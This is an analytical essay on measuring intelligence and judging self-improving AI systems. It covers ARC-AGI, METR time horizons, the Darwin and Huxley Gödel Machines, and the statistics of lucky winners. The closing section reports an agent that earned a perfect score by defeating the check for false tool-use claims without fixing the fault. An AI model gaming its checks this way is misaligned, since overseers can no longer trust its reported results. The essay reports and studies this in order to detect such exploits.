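An environment in Hibbard's model is a machine with n internal states that starts in state 1. At each step, a fixed table takes the current state and the agent's action and gives the next state, an observation and a reward. The agent never sees the state. The model includes every such machine with a number of states between a lower and an upper limit, and machines of the same size have equal weight. The lower limit prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score, as one does on the machine with chess built in. Because of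 the upper limit, weights don't have to shrink as environments get more complex, and larger machines can get more weight and more time for the agent to learn. A finite model can still be very large. Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits, which would make it a machine with at most 2^(10^90) states.

Under Hibbard's condition, no machine can be in the same state twice, so every agent's score is the plain average of the possible rewards.

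A two-step example is enough to show why. The actions are left and right, and each reward is 0 or 1. If the machine moves from state 1 to state 2 after the first action, its reward table has four entries, one for each action in each state, so there are 16 ways to fill it in. If it stays in state 1, the reward table has only two entries and there are four ways to fill it in. The table below gives the average total reward of three agents that all start with left.

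| Second action | Machine moves to a new state | Machine stays in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Left again, whatever happened | 1 | 1 |
| Same action after a reward, the other after none | 1 | 1.25 |
| The other action after a reward, same after none | 1 | 0.75 |

A sensible rule does better than a perverse one only when the state repeats. When the state is new, the first reward carries no information about the second, so the two rules do equally well.

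Hibbard's proof extends this to any number of steps. For any state and action, the proof pairs machines that differ only in the reward for taking that action in that state. The agent can reach the state only once, and until then it has seen the same things on both machines, so it is equally likely to take the action on either. Each possible reward therefore comes up equally often.

Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition that states never recur, because by the second law of thermodynamics some irreversible process is always under way. Even without that condition, learning would rarely help under equal weighting. With 1,000 states, an agent returns to an earlier state in only about 4 percent of ten-step runs, and learning can't help in the rest. People can learn in a universe that never repeats itself because new situations resemble old ones. Equal weighting makes that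 resemblance useless, because similar situations call for similar actions in only a small share of the environments.

Edmonds had already used a result of this type, the no-free-lunch theorem, to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. The theorem, by Wolpert and Macready, states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. Legg and Hutter reply that it assumes all problems are weighted equally, which Υ doesn't do. They allow that a more general theorem might limit how high computable agents can score, but knew of none.

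The reply is correct, though it doesn't show that unequal weights are enough to tell agents apart. Hibbard thought it would be interesting to build a universal machine on which all agents score almost the same, and Leike and Hutter's indifference prior later made all agents with a fixed lifetime score exactly the same. To distinguish agents, a measure has to put weight on environments where the past helps predict the future.

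### Weighting by the world we live in

Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with limits on program length and memory, and using numbers for actions and observations. Short programs that mix arithmetic with if-then branches mostly respond smoothly to an agent's actions, with occasional jumps. An agent can then expect similar actions to have similar results, as they usually do in the physical world. The limits include a minimum program length, which prevents anyone from giving a favoured environment a one-bit program. Someone still has to choose the language, but can defend the choice by comparing the environments to the physical world.

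Others have modelled different features of the world. Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) replaces 2^(−K) with any distribution over environments that the user considers realistic, and adds a second distribution over goals. It also offers a variant that divides performance by the computing resources used. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued in 2011 that a realistic environment contains other agents, and proposed letting those agents evolve along with the tests. The same year, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed sampling games written in a game description language. Games are practical for this because people have spent centuries inventing ones that take skill.

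Goertzel's measure is the most transparent, because the distribution is an explicit input. Two people with different ideas of the real world can use his formula and rank the same two versions of a program differently, but they can at least see where they disagree.

### Efficiency of learning

A skill raises a program's score on D whether the program learned it or someone built it in. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that unlimited training or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it has little or no ability to generalise. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks.

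For each task, Chollet picks a level of skill and considers the shortest program that reaches it, called the solution. The other terms are amounts of information, expressed as fractions of the information in the solution:

- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the part of the solution that is missing from the shortest program that does best on the training examples.
- Priors (P) are the part that the system already contains before training.
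- Experience (E) adds up the relevant information in the training data that the system didn't already have when it received it. A system that needs the same lesson twice is charged twice.

For one task and one course of training, the system earns

GD / (P + E).

Chollet averages this over the courses of training that lead to the required skill, and then over tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose skills matter more. The required level of skill affects a task's weight and determines which courses count, but a program gets no further credit for exceeding it.

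Suppose GD is 0.6 and four versions of a program all reach the required skill.

| Version | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs less training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Has half the solution built in | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Has the whole solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The third version needs only a fifth as much training information as the old one, but this doesn't raise its score because what it no longer has to learn is now in its code. The last version can do the task immediately but scores lowest. This ranking is right for someone who wants to know whether a rewrite produced a better learner, but nearly useless for someone who wants the task done. The formula also doesn't raise a program's score just for copying what it has learned into its own code, because the old version's experience becomes the new version's prior.

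It is less clear that this is what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. Legg and Hutter rejected a different kind of efficiency, the use of few computing resources. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's formula penalizes the use of information, not brain size or computing time, so the rat example is not an objection to it.

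Chollet's measure relies on shortest programs, so it again depends on the choice of reference machine. Suppose the solution to a puzzle is to rotate a shape. In one language this takes 40 bits, of which 30 describe rotation. A version of the program with a rotation routine already contains those 30 bits, so P, which measures its head start, is 0.75. In a second language, rotation is a built-in command and the solution takes 10 bits with or without the routine, so P is 0. This difference between languages should fade for long solutions, but Chollet's terms are uncomputable, as K is, so no one can check how far it has faded for a given task.

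### Where the ARC tests stand

Chollet also devised ARC-AGI, a test meant to capture the idea without the formula. Its first two editions consist of coloured-grid puzzles that the test-taker must work out from a few examples. The puzzles are meant to need only basic knowledge that all people share, so that priors are roughly equal. The organisers keep some of the puzzles secret.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85 percent. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. Under Chollet's formula, such a small model could conceivably outrank a much larger one with a better score, but the test can't show whether it does because it doesn't measure how much a system knew beforehand.

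The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions but gets no rules and no stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a program needs on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100 percent means matching them on every level. Counting actions is a rough way to penalize programs for needing more experience.

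The best verified score by a frontier model was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Its score depended on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. A "provider adapter" also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in Faisal's report on the December results.

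| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 0.1 points higher with the other. The tasks were of the same kind in both cases, so a tester has to fix the conditions, including the harness, as well as D before interpreting a gain.

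A program that rewrites itself could also rewrite its harness, which raises a further difficulty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Without any change to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 percent to 95.35 percent with this harness, partly because Zeng and colleagues reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result. Whether such a change counts as self-improvement when a program makes it to itself depends on where one draws the boundary of the program, and a tester who insists on the standard harness has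 decided in advance that it doesn't count.

### When the tasks run out

Programs can reach the maximum score on a fixed set of tasks, whereas no computable program can reach the maximum of Υ. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, it was 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. A successor could gain at most another 2.4 points on that version, even if it were far better at mathematics.

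The usual response is to write harder tasks. The ARC Prize organisers plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas. But when the tests change, a series of improvements may not add up to an overall improvement. Suppose a program's second version beats the first at arithmetic, and its third version beats the second at chess. The third version could still be worse than the first at both.

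| Version | Arithmetic | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |
| Third | 50% | 60% |

Suppose a program's second version beats the first on arithmetic, and the third beats the second on chess. Both rewrites pass their tests, yet the third version can still be worse than the first at both subjects. The remedy is to keep every old version and run it on each new set of tasks, which is easy with software.

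### A scale of human working time

METR's approach is to give tasks from different sets a common scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rate each task by how long it takes people with the relevant skills. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, to the model's successes and failures. One can write the curve as

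chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b determines how steeply success falls off. With b = 1 and a horizon of one hour, a model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

The unit has an everyday meaning, and harder tasks can be added to the scale according to how long humans take to do them. But a longer horizon doesn't guarantee a better program. Suppose a rewrite lengthens the horizon from 60 to 80 minutes but lowers b from 1 to 0.5. Success on 15-minute tasks then falls from 80 to about 70 percent. If METR had defined the horizon by 80 percent success, the same rewrite would have shortened it from 15 minutes to 5 and counted as a deterioration.

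In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the longest horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

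METR needed the harder tasks because its old ones were also becoming too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The newer model was probably better, but such a wide interval gives little indication of how much better. Long tasks are also expensive to time. People had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the 228-task suite that METR (2026) was using at the start of the year, and the other times were estimates.

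In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to see how much such errors matter. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. When two versions of a program are compared, an error that stretches all human times by the same factor stretches both horizons by that factor and doesn't change their ranking. This reasoning doesn't cover errors that grow with task length. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that.

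The horizon is still a score on a particular task distribution D, and METR itself stresses the need to define that distribution. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes in operating a computer by sight. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

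The largest gap may be in work that is hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. A program that had to choose its own D would be doing this kind of work.

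## How do self-improving systems judge their own changes?

Researchers have built coding agents that rewrite themselves, and in most cases people choose D for them in advance. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent edits its scaffold while the model stays the same, and scores on coding tasks determine which edits are worth building on.

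### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system of this kind. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files, and it repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few offspring make an agent a likelier choice, but every agent has a chance.
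2. Have the parent study the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, propose a new feature for itself and write the code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on a larger set of 50 or 60.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The benchmarks were SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, and from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on 50 Polyglot tasks. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a tool that replaces a single passage in a file, and a routine that attempts a task several times and picks the best result.

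Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or simplified.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, later agents couldn't use their improved coding skills to improve their successors. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. So more than half of the improvement didn't depend on agents getting better at improving agents. The evidence that they did get better is the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, where 10 points is only five tasks.

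The archive mattered more. Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, but their descendants scored higher than every earlier agent. A system that always built on the highest scorer would have abandoned that lineage.

The transfer tests gave mixed results. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 14.2 percent. The best agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent against the starting agent's 20.0 percent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original language model, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent and the starting agent 19.0 percent. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, beat the starting agent by little more than one point with either of two Claude models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other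 models, which seems right for the SWE-bench agent but doubtful for the Polyglot one.

### From proofs to scores

The system takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Goedel Machines* shows that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits of what a proof can establish. Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the proof requirement because nobody can supply a proof for most changes to a real agent. For example, a new testing tool might help in one set-up and confuse the agent in another.

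Self-improving systems have difficulty judging their own changes partly because no procedure can settle every case. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that improvement is undecidable in general, though it may still be possible to prove that a particular rewrite is an improvement. They observe that practical systems have replaced proofs with statistical estimates and still depend on benchmarks that people design.

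A proof of higher utility covers the rest of the machine's life, including its later rewrites, while a benchmark score covers only a few dozen tasks that the agent attempts today and is subject to luck. If an old and a new version can each solve half of all tasks, and each attempts its own random sample of 50, the new version will score higher about 46 percent of the time. Even if the new version is 5 percentage points worse, it will score higher about 27 percent of the time. A system that accepted every rewrite with a higher score would therefore accept many that didn't improve it and some that made it worse.

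Keeping an archive of agents limits the damage from a misleading score, because the score changes how often the system builds on an agent but doesn't delete the alternatives. However, neither the archive nor the score measures how good an agent's own rewrites will be. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead assume that an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding task.

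### Task scores and the capacity to improve

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) gives a formal definition that judges programs by the programs they generate. The definition uses a finite set of programs, the best of which is the target. Each program generates others at random with fixed probabilities, and a program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target. The system runs its current program and switches to the newly generated one if that program has a lower score.

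In Wang's example there are four programs, here called A, B, C and D, and A is the target.

| Program | Chance of writing A | B | C | D | Expected steps to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| D | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.06 |

B writes A three times out of four, so it needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 steps on average. D never writes A, but it writes B 58 percent of the time, so its score is 1/0.58 + 1.33 = 3.06. Wang computes the scores by starting at the target and repeatedly adding the program closest to it, given the programs already scored. This order resolves an apparent circularity in the definition, where the scores determine which switches the system makes and the switches determine the scores.

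In simulations with up to about a million programs, the expected number of steps grew only logarithmically with the number of programs. But Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores took longer than checking every program to find the best one. The definition makes the capacity to improve precise but doesn't offer a practical way to measure it. It also needs a separate measure to determine which program is the target.

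The Self-Taught Optimizer estimates that capacity by trial. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with an "improver" I, a program that takes a solution s and a scoring function u, asks a language model for better solutions, and returns the best one it gets. The improver's own score is

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s)) over a set of tasks.

û measures how good solutions are after the improver has worked on them. The improver then receives its own code as the solution and û as the scoring function, and tries to write a better improver while the language model stays the same.

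The main task was to find a hidden rule that labels strings of ten bits, given examples with some wrong labels. With GPT-4 as the language model, average scores on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, but they fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The original improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65 percent) than with GPT-4 (61 percent), mainly because GPT-4's more elaborate solutions tended to run out of time. So even a score for improving other programs was a misleading guide to which language model would make the improver better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues also note that an improver that is better at the tasks need not be better at optimizing its own code.

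One improver from the GPT-4 runs also beat the original on five tasks it had not been developed for. The gains ranged from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to about 54 points on a logic problem.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine by measuring how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. For that system, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. The Polyglot correlation means that an agent's own score accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

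They propose to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The agent's "clade-metaproductivity" is the expected performance of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends. (More exactly, it is the performance of the agent that the search would select from the clade.) The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates this by pooling test results:

estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

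Suppose agent X passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 24 and 27. Agent Y passes only 24, but its children pass 33 and 36. X scores higher than Y, but Y's clade (Y and its descendants) passes 93 of 180 tests, compared with 81 for X's clade. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on Y.

The next table compares three systems, each allowed up to 800 test attempts. All three started from an agent that scored 40.0 percent on SWE-bench and 20.3 percent on Polyglot. SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent, ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 attempts. The correlations give more weight to agents that were tested more.

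| System | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench | Final score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin | 0.285 | 0.383 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley | 0.778 | 0.626 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated the Huxley correlations, so the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict. The mismatch between an agent's score and its descendants' scores is probably real, but the low correlations may exaggerate it. A score from a few dozen tests is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even if the underlying abilities are closely related. A clade's score is less noisy because it rests on more tests.

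The final scores, 56.7 and 53.3 percent, are weaker evidence because they differ by only two tasks out of 60 (34 and 32 solved). The difference in computing time is clearer. On SWE-bench, the Huxley system used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin system used 1,231.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true clade-metaproductivity of every agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each rewrite uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none. It also defines utility as performance on the evaluation tasks. The theorem therefore addresses the neglect of later rewrites but not the dependence on D.

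*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more direct measure, "improvement@k". A fixed improver starts with one agent and produces up to k new ones, and the measure is how much better the best of these does than the starting agent on a separate test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to predict whether conferences would accept papers and to design rewards for robots, and it made large gains in both areas. But when agents from this version had to produce better graders of mathematics solutions, their improvement@50 was about zero.

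Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then let agents edit the procedure that proposes changes as well as the code that solves tasks. The agents produced much better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the improved procedure. This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs. However, the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of any gain may come from fixing that. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

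### Two more systems from 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that compares results across agents and tasks before an agent rewrites itself. Earlier systems usually based each rewrite on one agent's failure at one task. The comparisons led to workflow improvements that agents could reuse.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The search objective stays fixed within each period but can change at the start of the next. Its coding agents did better on two benchmarks than a baseline derived from the Huxley system, and it can also work on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing papers. But a score of 70 under one evaluator and 75 under the next doesn't show an improvement. Both agents have to be tested under the same evaluator, preferably one not used in the search.

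### Lucky winners

All these systems produce many variants and favour the ones that score well, which makes the best score misleading even if every test is fair. Suppose a system produces 100 variants that each truly solve half of all tasks, and tries each one on 50 tasks. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the excess is

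2.5 × 7.1 ≈ 18 points.

A self-improving system might test 100 variants of itself on 50 tasks each and keep the one with the highest score. If every variant can really solve half of such tasks, the winner will still score about 68 percent, which overstates its ability by about 18 points. The excess would be about 11 points with 10 variants and about 23 with 1,000. Testing each of the 100 variants on 200 tasks would halve the excess to about 9 points.

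Real variants differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead usually comes from ability. If true abilities also had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, the best of 100 would score about 25 points above the average, with half of that lead due to luck. Picking the top scorer would still be sensible, but its score would overstate its ability by about 12 points. Variants of one program also tend to fail at the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together, which makes the overstatement smaller.

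The published results show a gap of this kind. The best Polyglot agent of Zhang, Hu and colleagues solved 38.0 percent of the 50 search tasks but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both, at 14.0 and 14.2 percent, so the search tasks weren't noticeably easier for it. About 7 of the 24 points gained in the search disappeared on the full benchmark. Some of that loss may be due to luck and the rest to changes that suited those particular tasks.

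In *Hyperagents*, the improved agent's score also fell by 7.3 points, from 34.0 percent on the search tasks to 26.7 percent on the full set. But the starting agent's score fell too, from 14.0 to 8.4 percent, so the gain shrank only from 20.0 to 18.3 points.

### Held-out tasks and repeated trials

The simplest remedy is to keep some tasks out of the search and use them only for the final score. In the example with 100 equal variants, the winner would average 50 percent on 50 new tasks, and the false gain would disappear. For some of their domains, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use three separate sets of tasks to develop agents, choose among them and report the result. The final score becomes inflated again if a designer also uses the last set to choose, for example by comparing 100 finalists on it and keeping the best.

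Wang and colleagues offer evidence that some gains survive such a test. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, their agent improved from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks it had never seen from a related benchmark, it scored 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the starting agent, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. It solved one more of those 207 tasks than SWE-agent, a system designed by people.

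Testing on new tasks helps most if the final score excludes the earlier results. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its strongest SWE-bench agents on 140 more tasks but combined the results with those from the first 60. If luck raised an agent's score on the first 60 tasks by 16 percentage points, that luck would still add about 5 points to its score on all 200.

Repeating the whole search shows how much the result depends on chance during the run. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the first result was not a fluke. Repetition can also keep a designer from overstating a gain. Over five runs, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' system had a median score of 0.710 at predicting acceptance decisions, against 0.590 for the hand-adapted Darwin system, but the difference was not statistically significant. Repeated runs on the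 same tasks can't show whether those tasks happened to suit the system.

A statistical acceptance rule builds an allowance for luck into the decision. The Huxley-Gödel Machine returns its "best-belief" agent, the one with the highest cautious estimate of its true success rate. Suppose one agent has passed all of its 3 tests and another has passed 45 of 60. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, the first agent's true rate has a 99 percent chance of being above 32 percent, and the second's has a 99 percent chance of being above 60 percent. The rule therefore picks the second agent, even though the first passed every test.

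This protects against agents that look good because they have taken few tests, but it doesn't correct for the number of candidates. If 100 equal variants have all taken 50 tests, the rule still picks the one with the most passes. A stricter rule would require a larger lead as the number of candidates grows. With a known baseline of 50 percent and 50 tasks, a single variant would need a lead of about 12 points to keep the risk of a false acceptance near 5 percent. For 100 variants, the required lead would be about 23 points, which would also exclude many real improvements. More tasks would lower both figures, and giving every version the same tasks, as Legg and Veness recommend, would make small differences easier to detect.

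*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeatedly optimizing on a fixed test may produce gains specific to that test. It explores whether agents can choose changes without task scores, by inspecting the code of different variants and combining compatible features. Because this kind of search doesn't use scores, it can't favour variants that scored well by luck. Someone still has to test the final agent to learn whether it is better.

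### Exploited scores

Some systems have raised their scores by exploiting the measurement instead of improving. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in which the language model reported using tools that it had not used. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another got a perfect score after only two rewrites, but the researchers found that it had defeated the check without fixing the fault.

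Adding tasks or repeating trials doesn't reveal that a program is exploiting a flawed check, because the exploit can earn a perfect score every time. Held-out tasks don't reveal it either if they use the same check. Detecting the exploit takes other evidence, such as a reading of the changed code or a different measure of the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the scoring code from agents while the agents rewrote themselves, and report that exploits were more frequent when the code was visible.
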